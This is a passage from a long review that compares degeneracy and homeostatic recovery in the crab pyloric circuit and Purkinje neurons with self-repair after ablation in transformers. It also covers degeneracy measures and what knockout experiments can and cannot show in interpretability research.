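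Gonçalves and colleagues looked for such a route in the pyloric model, between two circuits with very different conductances and almost the same rhythm. They found a path along which the rhythm stayed probable, and the simulated rhythm hardly changed along it. When they moved at right angles to the path, in the direction in which the probability fell fastest, the circuit stopped producing a pyloric rhythm after only 1/27 of the path's length. Modellers call directions like the first "sloppy" and directions like the second "stiff".

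The path connects only two working circuits, so it does not prove that all working circuits form one region. Gonçalves and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot rule out separate regions of working values that their simulations missed. A living circuit could follow such a path only if some process in its cells adjusted many conductances together in the right proportions.

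## How do neurons and circuits compensate when a component is lost or disturbed?

A neuron or circuit can keep working after a loss for several reasons. The loss alters the cell's voltage, which may change the remaining currents within milliseconds. Over hours or days, the cell may also make different channels. Or the lost component may have mattered so little in that particular animal that the circuit kept working without any response. In that case, a different stress may stop the circuit in one animal but not in another.

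### Currents that change at once

The current through one type of channel is

I = g × m × (V − E)

Here g is the maximal conductance, and m is the fraction of the channels that are open. V is the voltage across the membrane, and E is the voltage at which this current would stop. For most channel types, m depends on the voltage. All the channels share one membrane, so if one current shrinks and the voltage changes, the other currents change too, even though their g values stay the same.

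In *Robustness of Burst Firing in Dissociated Purkinje Neurons*, Swensen and Bean (2005) reduced the inward sodium current in Purkinje neurons, large cells in the cerebellum that often respond to a stimulus with a burst of spikes, and found that the cells kept bursting. They had separated the cells from the brains of young mice, so no other neuron could help to preserve the bursts. The result is surprising because the small net inward current that drives the cell towards the next spike is the difference between several much larger inward and outward currents. A modest change in any of these could wipe out the difference.

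A neuron can keep bursting after losing some of its sodium current, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the inward currents after a spike total 100 units and the outward currents total 90, leaving a net inward current of 10. A loss of sodium current lowers the inward total to 80. If the outward currents stayed at 90, the net current would flow outward and the burst would end. But a smaller sodium current makes the spikes lower, and lower spikes open fewer of the potassium channels that carry the outward current. If the outward total falls to 72, a net inward current of 8 remains and the burst continues. The cell compensates without making new channels, just as a transformer's weights do not change during an ablation.

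Swensen and Bean also studied a lifelong loss, in mice without the gene for the sodium channel Nav1.6. Purkinje neurons from these mice still fired in bursts, but by a different mechanism. Their calcium current had changed, and so had its coupling to the potassium channels that calcium opens. Calcium current flows inward and supports the burst, while the calcium it brings in opens potassium channels that oppose the burst. A change in either the current or the coupling can therefore shift the small net current after a spike.

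The compensation in the knockout mice preserved bursting but not normal spikes, so whether it counts as complete depends on which output is measured. Swensen and Bean compared bursts in 16 cells without Nav1.6 and 19 normal cells. On average, spikes started at −43 mV and peaked at +32 mV in the knockout cells, compared with −53 mV and +41 mV in the normal cells. The spikes were about equally wide. The intervals between them averaged 8.4 ms in the knockout cells and 6.4 ms in the normal ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

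### Channels that the cell makes in response

A pyloric neuron can also offset a disturbance by making more channels of another type. MacLean, Zhang and colleagues (2003) showed this in *Activity-Independent Homeostasis in Rhythmically Active Neurons* by injecting lobster neurons with RNA from a gene called *shal*. The cells used the RNA to make extra channels for the A-current, the potassium current that delays the next burst. Zhang, Oliva and colleagues (2003), from the same laboratory, identify the injected cells as PD neurons, which belong to the pacemaker group.

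The A-current grew greatly, but the PD neurons' firing hardly changed. The h-current, which brings the next burst forward, had grown in linear proportion to the A-current. To test whether this growth kept the firing normal, MacLean and colleagues blocked the h-current with a drug, and the effect of the extra A-current appeared. Without this test, one could have concluded that the A-current has little influence on these neurons.

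MacLean and colleagues also injected neurons with RNA for a defective Shal channel that cannot carry A-current. The h-current still rose by a large amount. The defective channels could not have altered the cell's firing by adding A-current, so a change in firing cannot have triggered the rise. They conclude that the Shal protein itself is coupled to the h-current. The extra h-current in these neurons has no added A-current to offset, so it should disturb their firing.

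This coupling may also explain why the two currents rise and fall together across lobsters, without any process that checks the rhythm.

Firing can also change the h-current. In *Tonic Nanomolar Dopamine Enables an Activity-Dependent Phase Recovery Mechanism*, Rodgers, Fu and colleagues (2011) found that a high dose of dopamine, a neuromodulator, shortened the bursts of the spiny lobster's LP neuron and shifted their place in the cycle. During a one-hour application, the timing recovered over tens of minutes. The shorter bursts had caused a lasting change in the maximal conductance of the h-current, but only because a much lower, steady level of dopamine was also present. The h-current can therefore respond to a channel protein in one pyloric neuron and to burst length in another, so a rise in the h-current does not by itself show which signal caused it.

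### How the pyloric rhythm returns

*When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, a 2026 modelling study, reviews experiments in which researchers cut off the chemical signals from neighbouring ganglia. The disrupted rhythm returns to normal over several days, but it may first appear and vanish several times, in episodes called bouts, before it becomes stable.

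Single neurons also recover. A pyloric neuron removed from the ganglion and kept in saline is silent at first, and stimulating it produces a steady train of spikes. After three days, the same stimulus produces bursts. This change must come from within the cell, since it no longer has any synapses. The evidence suggests that cells sense their own activity through the calcium that enters them, and respond by changing how many channels they make and where they place them in the membrane.

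Circuits often recover with different conductances from the ones they had before the disturbance. Different crabs produce the rhythm with different combinations of conductances, so a single crab also has more than one way to recover it.

### Sensor, target and adjustment

Most models of homeostatic plasticity work like a thermostat. A sensor measures the neuron's recent activity, usually through its calcium level, and the model adjusts the cell's conductances to bring activity closer to a target. For example, if activity is too low, the cell gains channels that excite it or loses channels that quiet it.

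The 2026 study uses a simple version of this rule. Let a be a neuron's average output over a recent window of up to 10 seconds, on a scale from 0 (silent) to 1 (maximal). Let θ be the neuron's excitability, a single number that stands in for its conductances. The target is a range from a lower bound L to an upper bound U, and θ changes as follows:

τ × dθ/dt = L − a, if a is below L

τ × dθ/dt = 0, if a is between L and U

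τ × dθ/dt = U − a, if a is above U

The constant τ sets the speed. With a target range from 0.30 to 0.35 and τ = 100 seconds, the rule works like this:

| Average activity a | Distance from the range | Change in excitability θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 too low | rises by 0.001 per second |
| 0.32 | none | none |
| 0.50 | 0.15 too high | falls by 0.0015 per second |

The adjustment shrinks as the neuron approaches its target and stops when the neuron reaches it. Because the rule does not store the neuron's original excitability, the neuron can end up with a different excitability.

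In the model, the rule acts at least 50 times more slowly than the neurons, so a single burst barely changes θ. Biological recovery is even slower, taking hours or days, while one cycle of the rhythm takes about a second.

### When single-cell rules restore the order of the circuit

The rhythm depends on the order in which cells fire, but a rule of this kind uses only each cell's average activity. If the LP and PY neurons fired in the wrong order, each for its usual share of the cycle, their average activity would be normal, so the rule would not correct the order. It is therefore puzzling that crabs recover the right order so reliably.

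Earlier modellers tried to solve this with better sensors. One model had three calcium sensors that responded at different speeds, which helped it distinguish bursts from steady firing, but it still failed from some starting points. Another group applied these sensors to a large set of model pyloric circuits and found no settings that completely separated working circuits from faulty ones.

Stolting and Beer (2026) instead looked for the conditions under which a simple rule is good enough. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly copies the best candidates and alters them at random, to build 100 three-cell circuits that fire in the right order with realistic timing. They then shifted the excitability of the LP and PD neurons in each circuit and let a homeostatic rule adjust the same two values. They used a second evolutionary search to find good settings for the rule, such as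 its targets and speed.

For 71 circuits, the search found at least one rule that restored the rhythm from every starting point tested. For another 26, it found rules that worked from only some starting points, and for the remaining three, it found no rule that worked.

To explain the difference, the researchers mapped all the circuits that a rule could reach by changing the two values. In lobsters, LP bursts for about 26% of the cycle and PD for about 39%, so their average outputs in a normal rhythm should be close to 0.26 and 0.39. A rule with these targets will stop at a normal rhythm, but also at any other stable circuit with the same averages, such as one in which neither cell bursts and both hold a steady output at those levels. So whether the rhythm comes back depends on where the disturbance left the circuit.

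A rule succeeds from every starting point if, among the circuits it can reach, only those with the right rhythm have its target averages. Such averages existed for 80 of the 100 circuits. In 14 others, every combination of averages that occurred with the right rhythm also occurred without it. In one circuit, raising LP's excitability lowered its average activity, because the change also altered how the other cells acted on it. In that circuit, a rule that raised LP's excitability to correct low activity would push the circuit further from its target.

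A few circuits did not behave as these maps predicted. In one, some rules made the excitabilities cycle, at about 975 seconds per round, without ever reaching the target.

These maps also explain why narrow target ranges worked best. A wider range can let the rule stop at more faulty circuits, but not at more working ones. None of the fully successful rules allowed PD a range wider than 0.373.

Homeostatic rules can also do harm. In some of the simulations, a circuit that already had the right rhythm lost it because its averages did not match the targets and the rule kept adjusting. The researchers suggest that bouts may occur because a recovering circuit passes through working combinations on its way to the one that meets its targets. If so, the cells' average activity during a bout should differ from their average after the rhythm has settled, which an experiment could check.

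Different crabs have different conductances, so a species would need a rule that works for many circuits. Among all pairs of circuits that some rule could reliably restore, a single rule worked for both members in 3,057 of 3,160 pairs (97%). In a second set of circuits, selected only for burst order and not for realistic timing, the share was 69%. Circuits with closely matching outputs can therefore have different parameters and still often share a rule.

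Recovery was more reliable when the rule could also adjust PY, and 99 of the 100 circuits then had a rule that restored the rhythm from every starting point. Adjusting PY lets the rule reach more circuits, including faulty ones, but it also provides a third average for distinguishing faulty circuits from working ones.

These success rates probably overstate how well a circuit would recover from a lost component. The disturbances changed only values that the rule could adjust, so a working setting always remained within reach. A circuit that permanently loses a channel needs a new working combination of its other conductances, and there may be none within the range that the cell can reach. The model also leaves out random noise, which could make working and faulty averages harder to tell apart.

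### A change that does not compensate

A circuit can change after a disturbance without compensating for it. In a short conference abstract, *Investigating synaptic plasticity in the crab Cancer borealis pyloric circuit*, Archila and Prinz (2012) tested the synapse from LP to the PD neurons, the only feedback the pacemaker group receives from the cells it drives. They disturbed the whole rhythm by holding the voltage of one PD neuron 25 mV above or below its baseline of −60 mV, and measured the synapse before, during and after.

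The synapse is inhibitory, so when Archila and Prinz raised PD's voltage, it should have become stronger to pull the voltage back down. Instead, it became markedly weaker. They then considered whether the weaker synapse might correct some other feature of the rhythm. They used more than 4 million circuits from the 2004 simulation to work out how a change in this synapse affects features such as cycle length and burst timing. The change did not oppose the disturbance in any of the features they examined.

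### Differences that appear only under stress

Two circuits with the same rhythm but different conductances may respond differently to the same stress. For example, pyloric rhythms in saline break down when researchers heat the circuits enough, but they break down differently in different crabs.

Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, catalogued these failures using recordings from 426 crabs, which covered normal conditions, changes in temperature and acidity, and the loss of neuromodulatory input. The researchers divided the recordings into 94,844 segments of 20 seconds each and described each segment by the timing of LP's and PD's spikes. An algorithm placed segments with similar firing near one another on a two-dimensional map, and the researchers labelled the clusters by inspecting examples.

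The regular rhythm made up 57% of the pieces of recording. In some of the rest, PD went on bursting regularly while LP skipped cycles, fired single spikes or fell silent. In others, both cells fired irregularly. The type of disturbance affected how likely each state was and how likely the circuit was to switch from one to another. Under normal conditions the circuits looked much more alike, and measures such as cycle length typically varied by about 10% across 346 crabs. Because the recordings contain only spikes, they cannot be used to determine which difference in conductances led to which kind of failure.

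A model can show this, because the researcher knows every conductance in it. In *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020) simulated circuits of two neurons that inhibit each other and so take turns firing, an arrangement that underlies many rhythmic movements. They used data from the crab's stomatogastric ganglion but did not model its pyloric circuit. Their 750 model neurons allowed 281,625 pairs, about half of which could produce the alternating rhythm with suitable synapses. They chose 7,690 working circuits for closer study, and in each of these one cell fired almost exactly half a cycle after the other.

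They then raised or lowered one conductance in 15 steps and calculated how close the timing stayed, on average, to its original value. Circuits that had behaved alike now differed greatly. Certain combinations of conductances predicted how a circuit would respond to a particular change, even when the researchers left the other conductances out of the prediction. They could also predict how well a circuit would withstand two changes at once from how well it withstood each alone:

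θ₁₂ = (αθ₁ + βθ₂)^γ

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the circuit's stability under each change alone, θ₁₂ is its stability under both together, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the simulations. In the homeostatic rule, θ instead denotes excitability.

*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, the 2025 study of 100 pyloric models, compares changes to the 27 conductances within each model's three cells with changes to the seven synapses between them. The researchers multiplied each conductance of one kind by a random factor and left the other kind unchanged. At the largest setting, the factor ranged from 0, which removes the conductance, to 2, which doubles it. They repeated this 1,000 times for each model and each size of change, and used a program they had trained on 1,200 examples to determine whether the result was still a pyloric rhythm.

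The models differed in how much change they could tolerate, but all 100 tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes within their cells. In one simulation, the sodium conductance in the LP neuron fell while a potassium conductance rose, and LP stopped spiking. In the PY neuron, sodium conductance also fell, but the same type of potassium conductance fell even further, and PY kept spiking. The drop in potassium conductance compensated for the drop in sodium conductance by chance, since nothing in the model links the two.

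The main comparison is not quite even, because it changes 27 conductances in one case and seven in the other. A further test changed only two conductances at a time in two of the models, from zero to twice their original values. For sodium and one potassium conductance in the same cell, 49–61% of the combinations preserved the rhythm, depending on the cell and the model. For pairs of synapses, 62–94% did. This supports the overall result, though only for two models and a few pairs of conductances.

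The simulated currents respond to voltage, so these models can compensate immediately, as Purkinje neurons do. But they have no rule for making new channels, so they show how much change a circuit can withstand before slow compensation begins. A crab that loses its rhythm under the same change might regain it days later.

The editors of eLife note in their assessment of *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* that the result may not hold for other circuits. All the synapses in the model are inhibitory, and strengthening an inhibitory synapse has less and less effect as the receiving cell's voltage nears the value at which the synaptic current stops. Excitatory synapses can trigger further inward currents that amplify their effect, so circuits that depend mainly on excitation may be more sensitive to synaptic changes.

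## Is self-repair a form of degeneracy?

Self-repair and degeneracy overlap, but neither is a form of the other. When a backup head copies the name that the ablated name movers would have copied, a different part does the same job, which fits the biological definition of degeneracy. The other mechanisms of self-repair restore some of the logit without any part taking over the lost function. Pyloric degeneracy also holds across many undamaged animals, whereas self-repair is one network's response to an ablation.

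### The case for

Edelman and Gally define degeneracy as the ability of different structures to perform the same function or yield the same output. Their definition sets no conditions on damage, timing or the number of individuals. The name movers and backup heads in GPT-2 small seem to qualify, because they have different weights and can both raise the logit of "Mary".

Some biologists include recovery in the concept of degeneracy. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022) write in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* that after a lesion in a highly degenerate system, a component that normally does something else can take over the lost function. This describes a backup head quite well.

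*Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* distinguishes degeneracy from redundancy differently. Being able to lift a cup with either hand is degenerate, while using both hands is redundant because it takes more of the body than the task needs. By this standard, the backup heads in GPT-2 small are mainly degenerate and slightly redundant, because they contribute to the logit difference while the name movers are working but contribute about three times as much once the name movers are removed.

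### When two parts count as different

The definition of degeneracy is hard to apply to a transformer because all 144 heads in GPT-2 small have the same design and differ only in their weights. Overlap between heads is degeneracy if weights count as structure, since no two heads are then alike, and redundancy if only the design counts.

Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, find the same problem in biology. They discuss a review that illustrates redundancy and degeneracy with one neuron and its four inputs. When each input is strong enough to make the neuron fire by itself, the review calls the inputs redundant. When the inputs are weaker and only certain combinations make the neuron fire, it calls those combinations degenerate. Only the strength of the synapses differs between the two cases, so the distinction depends on counting synaptic strength as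 structure.

Paclet and Duprat avoid the problem by comparing effects. Redundant parts are interchangeable in every context, whereas degenerate parts match in one context and diverge in others. *Networked buffering*, a paper on robustness in biological systems, makes a similar distinction. Observing a system in a single context therefore cannot show degeneracy. Paclet and Duprat cite an experiment on two circuits of the crab's gastric mill, the part of the stomach that grinds food. The circuits behaved alike under normal conditions, differently under one disturbance, and indistinguishably under another. Testing a single new context may therefore miss a real difference.

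### The case against

Degeneracy of the kind found in the 2004 pyloric simulation requires at least two sets of parameters, so self-repair in a single network does not qualify. Each working circuit in the simulation had its own conductances, which correspond to a transformer's weights. During self-repair, the weights stay the same and only the activity changes.

On this point, the closest biological counterpart of self-repair is a Purkinje neuron that keeps bursting after losing some of its sodium current, even though its remaining channels don't change.

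Self-repair and degeneracy can each occur without the other. Codons for the same amino acid are degenerate, but no compensation is involved. When a head is ablated, normalization can restore part of the logit even though no other structure performs that head's function.

Another objection is that the output after self-repair usually differs from the original. Paclet and Duprat stress that whether two states are equivalent depends on the output one chooses. Elbow movements of 43° and 47° might count as the same if the output is a rough amplitude, but not if it is the exact timing of the nerve signals. The 2004 simulation had an explicit tolerance for each measure of timing, but researchers have no agreed tolerance for language models. Many ablations leave the top-ranked token unchanged, but almost none preserve the exact logit.

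### Which mechanisms pass

Backup heads are the best candidates for degeneracy because they perform the function lost when the name movers are ablated. Whether they are degenerate or merely redundant depends on how they compare with the name movers in other contexts. Rushing and Nanda saw backup heads copy names on ordinary text with nothing ablated, so the two kinds of head overlap beyond the name task. They also differ, since some backup heads do not favour the right name.

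These comparisons are not entirely fair, because heads in different layers read different versions of the residual stream. An exact copy of a name mover placed two layers later would read a stream that already contains the answer, and might behave differently for that reason alone. A fair test would give the name movers and backup heads identical inputs from many kinds of text and compare what they write. Rushing and Nanda nearly did this by giving the backup heads the name movers' usual input, but they tested only one task.

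Copy suppression fits only the second half of Edelman and Gally's definition, "yield the same output". The knockout weakens both the name movers' support for "Mary" and L10H7's suppression of it, so the logit difference stays nearly the same, much as the h-current and A-current in lobster neurons offset each other. The transformer's configurations before and after the knockout are therefore degenerate as wholes, but L10H7 is not a degenerate counterpart of the name movers because it never performs their function.

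L10H7 has a partial counterpart in L11H10, the other opposing head, which takes over some of the suppression when L10H7 is ablated. The same head can thus be degenerate or redundant with respect to one function and only a source of release with respect to another.

The neurons behind anti-erasure are like L10H7 if they only oppose the answer less than before. Some parts switch to supporting it. In Llama, the strongest counterweight that Ahmad and colleagues examined opposed the right verdict by 0.10 in the intact model and supported it by 0.25 at the most extreme dose. Such a part might be doing the lost job, but the sign of its contribution alone can't show this. One would also have to check that it uses the same evidence about whether the statement is true.

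Normalization fails on both counts, because it only rescales what the other parts have written.

### Self-repair and the pyloric circuit compared

The pyloric circuit shows both degeneracy across animals and slow recovery within one animal. The table lists them separately because they differ in most rows.

| | Self-repair | Pyloric degeneracy | Pyloric recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system or a population | one network | many animals or model circuits | one animal |
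| Before or after damage | after an ablation | no damage needed | after a disturbance |
| Do the parameters change? | no, the weights are fixed | they differ between animals | yes, the conductances change |
| Time taken | within a single run | none, since each circuit already works | hours to days |
| How fully the output is restored | about 70% of a lost logit for middle layers, highly variable for single heads | nothing is lost; burst order and relative timing match, tempo varies | the normal rhythm often returns, sometimes after several bouts |
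| What produced the capacity | training, plus a normalization step that designers built in | more adjustable conductances than the rhythm has requirements | processes in the cell that regulate its channels |

Every copy of a released model has identical weights, so two laboratories that ablate the same head in Pythia-1B are studying the same individual. When Wang and colleagues and Gong and colleagues measured different losses after the same knockout in GPT-2 small, the difference must have come from the sentences or the procedure. If two laboratories got different results from crabs, the difference could also come from the animals, since no two crabs have the same set of conductances.

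In Bernard's notation, y = fᵢ(x), all copies of a model share one f. Running the model on a million tokens describes that f precisely but gives little evidence about how another network trained for the same purpose would respond. Changing the weights creates a new individual, though perhaps not a very different one, since assistant training did not reverse the responses that Ahmad and colleagues measured.

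### Separately trained networks

A set of networks that learned the same task in separate training runs corresponds to a population of crabs. When the networks are small, researchers can work out in detail what each one learned.

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues trained networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. Earlier researchers had found networks that represent each number as an angle and add the angles. Each hour is 30°, so 8 is 240° and 6 is 180°. Their sum is 420°, or 60° after a full turn, which is 2 o'clock. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm.

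Other networks learned the Pizza algorithm, which uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 210°, and doubling that gives 420°, the same answer. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. For example, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, which has no direction. When the numbers are nearly opposite, the midpoint is close to the centre and the signal is weak.

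This weakness may help explain why, as they also found, networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel. If each copy arranges the numbers around its circle in a different order, two numbers that are opposite in one copy may not be opposite in another. Which algorithm a network learns depends on its width and the strength of its attention, and the change between them is sharp.

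The Clock and Pizza networks resemble two crabs with different conductances because they reach the same answers by different means. One could tell them apart by testing pairs of nearly opposite numbers, which weaken the signal from a single Pizza circuit but not from a Clock circuit.

However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network follow the same algorithm at a more abstract level. It compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that several remainders together can identify a number. For example, 11 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4. In one Pizza network that adds numbers modulo 59, a group of neurons responds strongly to numbers about 4 apart. Other groups use other spacings, and together they single out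 the answer. The researchers found the same pattern in a Clock network. So whether two networks have different solutions depends on how much detail the description includes, just as how we classify the neuron's four inputs depends on what counts as structure.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starts and found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. This is less like degeneracy than it may seem. Two networks can divide the same computation among their neurons differently, so the finding doesn't show that the models use different algorithms.

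Ahmad and colleagues' results allow a looser comparison, because they studied four language models from different companies. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict margin, but the layers of these neurons differed between models. Llama used a single neuron in layer 18, Qwen used two in layers 22 and 24, and Gemma used two in layers 28 and 33. In the models with two such neurons, disturbing both at low doses moved the later parts by more than the sum of their separate effects. Ahmad and colleagues explain that when they disturbed only one neuron, the other still carried part of the signal. This overlap exists within one intact model and does not require any part to switch on.

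These models also differ in size, design and training data, so it is unclear which of these caused the differences. The Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues compared differ in size but not in training text, and the 410M and 1B models recovered from the same loss using different parts. Two networks that respond differently to the same damage resemble crabs under stress more closely than a single network repairing itself does.

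Researchers have begun to measure such differences in recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves at each step. Paclet and Duprat cite work on "solution degeneracy" by Huang and colleagues (2025), who measure how much separately trained networks vary in their responses to inputs unlike those in training. This meets Paclet and Duprat's requirement of testing outside the original context. To apply the method to self-repair, researchers would need to train many copies of one small transformer from different random starts, choose those that do equally well on the name task, and ablate the name movers in each. If the copies kept different amounts of the logit difference, or restored it through different parts, they would show the kind of hidden variation that crabs show when heated.

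### Retraining after pruning

Slow compensation in a neuron changes its parameters, so the counterpart in a transformer is further training after part of the model is removed. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) deleted neurons that represented particular concepts in language models, then continued training the models. The models quickly regained performance. Some concepts reappeared in earlier layers, and others moved to neurons that had already represented something similar.

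As in the pyloric circuit, the function returned with different parameters. But training adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the model's final output, whereas a pyloric neuron seems to sense only its own activity. Retraining should therefore be less likely to stop at a solution in which each part's activity is normal but the final output is wrong.

Retraining also makes copies of a model differ. If two laboratories delete the same neurons from the same model and retrain it on different texts, their copies will have different weights and may recover in different ways. A population of such copies would be more like the crabs than the original copies were. Because they all started from the same known model, an experimenter could trace every difference to what happened after the deletion.

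### Measures of degeneracy and redundancy

Tononi and colleagues proposed a way to calculate how degenerate and how redundant a system is. Their 1999 measures rest on mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a set of parts A and an output O,

MI(A; O) = H(A) + H(O) − H(A, O)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, usually in bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so it does not show whether the parts affect the output or the reverse, or whether something else affects both. Tononi and colleagues therefore inject random noise into the parts and measure how much of it reaches the output. They write the result as MIᴾ, where P stands for perturbation.

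Let X be the whole system of n parts, and let Xⱼᵏ be the j-th subset of k parts. Redundancy is

R(X; O) = Σⱼ MIᴾ(Xⱼ¹; O) − MIᴾ(X; O)

This adds up what each part conveys by itself and subtracts what all the parts convey together. Degeneracy is

D(X; O) = Σₖ [⟨MIᴾ(Xⱼᵏ; O)⟩ − (k/n) MIᴾ(X; O)]

where the angle brackets mean the average over all subsets of size k, and k runs from 1 to n. If half the parts conveyed half the information, and so on for every size, D would be zero. D is large if small groups of parts already convey much of what the whole system conveys.

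The table gives idealized values for three invented systems of four parts, with information in arbitrary units.

| System | 1 part | 2 parts | 3 parts | 4 parts | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| each part affects its own output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| four copies affect one output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| each part affects a different mixture of two outputs | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

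The copies have the highest redundancy and the different mixtures have the highest degeneracy. In the system with different mixtures, any two parts can do everything that all four can, but no two parts are interchangeable. The copies have a D of 1.5, so a positive value alone does not prove that a system is degenerate. The difference in D between the two systems grows with the number of parts. Ten copies reach 4.5, while ten parts that affect different mixtures of five outputs reach 12.5. Tononi and colleagues found in simulations that degeneracy was low when parts acted independently or were fully redundant, and high when they overlapped but could also act separately.

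R also has a weakness, because it subtracts any information that appears only when parts act together. For example, suppose an AND gate's two inputs are normally off and the noise switches an input on half the time. Noise in one input never reaches the output, but noise in both conveys 0.81 bits, so R is 0 + 0 − 0.81 = −0.81. For an OR gate with the same inputs, R is 1 + 1 − 0.81 = 1.19.

The result for the OR gate depends on the state of the input that receives no noise. If both inputs are normally on, noise in either one never reaches the output, because the other input keeps the output on. R is then −0.81, the same as for the AND gate, although the OR gate is the textbook case of redundancy. A measurement on an intact transformer could go wrong in the same way, because its other parts are working while one part receives noise. D is also negative, at −0.41. Kocaoglu and Alexander also saw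 negative values for some individual networks, and say the biological meaning of these values is unclear.

### Could anyone compute them for a transformer?

The number of subsets is the obvious obstacle. Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011) point out in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy* that there are more than 10³⁰ ways to divide a network of 100 nodes in two. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. A researcher could estimate the averages from a random sample of subsets, but would still have to estimate entropies, which is harder. Kocaoglu and Alexander simulated networks of 10 on/off nodes for 1,000 time steps. When they tried 100 nodes, which have 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, their entropy estimates stopped increasing once they perturbed more than about 20 nodes. Kocaoglu and Alexander conclude that the calculation is infeasible even for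 moderately sized networks.

They also found that the measure can count a nonfunctional part as robust. In networks without random variation, cutting connections raised the measured degeneracy because isolated nodes kept a constant output. The effect reversed when they gave every node a small chance of flipping at random. An ablated head that always writes the same average vector might also be counted as robust.

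Researchers have applied the measures or variants of them to simulated neurons, to gene networks and, in *Entropy, mutual information, and systematic measures of structured spiking neural networks* (2019), to networks of spiking model neurons. No one appears to have computed them for a transformer.

A restricted version seems feasible. The three name movers, eight backup heads and two opposing heads make 13 parts, which have 8,192 subsets. Resample ablation with randomly chosen replacement sentences already injects noise. If the original sentence is fixed, nothing else in the network varies, so the information a subset conveys is the entropy of the output, which one can estimate by binning the results. With 1,000 runs per subset, each sentence would need about 8 million runs of a small model.

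The output would have to include more than the logit difference. If it is a single number, two heads with different roles can look like copies. Using the logits of several names, or the answers to several kinds of sentence, would reveal their differences. The result would still be an average over subsets. Albert and colleagues criticize R for this, since it gives a single number without showing which parts are redundant.

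The calculation could also separate normalization from the other mechanisms. Paclet and Duprat suggest computing degeneracy twice for a model of a limb, once with muscle activation as the output and once with the resulting movement. The difference would show what the muscles and joints contribute. In a transformer, the two outputs could be the logits before and after division by the stream's size. Any difference would come from normalization, because the 13 heads, the noise and the sentences would be the same in both calculations.

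## What can a knockout show in a transformer that compensates?

Ablating a component shows how well the rest of the network performs without it, but researchers usually want to know what the component does in the intact network. A single ablation would answer both questions if the remaining components didn't compensate for the loss. In transformers they do, so a single ablation supports fewer conclusions than people often draw from it.

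### What follows from one ablation

An unchanged output does not show that the ablated part was uninvolved. The three name movers in GPT-2 small supply the answer on the name task, yet ablating all three reduced the model's logit difference by only 5%. McGrath and colleagues warn against calling a part unimportant just because ablating it has little effect. The backup heads are also easy to miss, because ablating one of them while the name movers are working changes little.

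More careful measurements of single heads do not solve this problem, as Gong and colleagues prove with a small example. Suppose the logit of the right answer is

logit = base + q + (1 − q) × b

where "base" is what the rest of the network contributes. The value of q is 1 if the main heads are present and 0 if they are missing, and b is 1 or 0 in the same way for a backup head. Another head, n, has no influence on the logit at all. While the main heads are present, (1 − q) × b is zero, so removing the backup changes nothing, and neither does removing n. A tiny change to either head has no effect either. Any score based on one head at a time in the intact network therefore rates the backup and the useless head equally. Once the main heads are gone, the logit depends on b and still not on n.

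A null result can also come from the choice of replacement output. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". A head that only signals that the answer is a country produces nearly the same output on both. Swapping its output between the prompts therefore has little or no effect, even though the model may need the head for either answer.

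A small knockout effect does not show that a part is minor. If the rest of the model makes up for 70% of the loss, knocking out a layer that adds 2 logits has the same effect as knocking out one that adds 0.6 and has no substitute.

If knocking out a part has a large effect, the output depends on that part, but the part does not necessarily perform the function. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" when both words are present. Replacing the head's output, the neuron's output, or the representation of either word with its value on random words breaks the completion. Each of the four seems to account for the whole function, so we cannot tell from the size of the effect where the network stores the link to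 "Prize".

Inserting the neuron's normal output into a run on random words restores the completion. That output comes from a run in which the head and both words were intact, so it already includes their effects. The restoration therefore doesn't show that the neuron alone is responsible.

A knockout can show that a model needs a component for a task without showing that the component performs the task. GPT-2 small, for example, fails at the name task without its first MLP layer, which acts long before the name movers. That layer probably prepares tokens for many tasks rather than choosing between the names.

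Comparing the direct effect with the total effect narrows the possibilities. McGrath and colleagues found that the two hardly correlated in their model except in the late layers, so neither can replace the other.

| Direct effect | Total effect | What the part may be | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| large | large | writes the answer and has no substitute | the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" circuit |
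| large | small | writes the answer, but other parts offset its loss | the name movers |
| small | large | supplies information that later parts need | the four heads that steer the name movers |
| small | small | irrelevant, or a backup | the backup heads |

### Is a rough ranking enough?

Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair does limited harm to the search for circuits, the small sets of parts that a model uses for particular tasks. The search only has to separate important parts from unimportant ones, a few parts usually matter far more than the rest, and repair is usually partial. For example, suppose one head contributes 2 logits and most others contribute less than 0.05. If later parts restore 70% of the loss when that head is knocked out, its measured effect is 0.6 logits, which is still more than twelve times that of most other heads.

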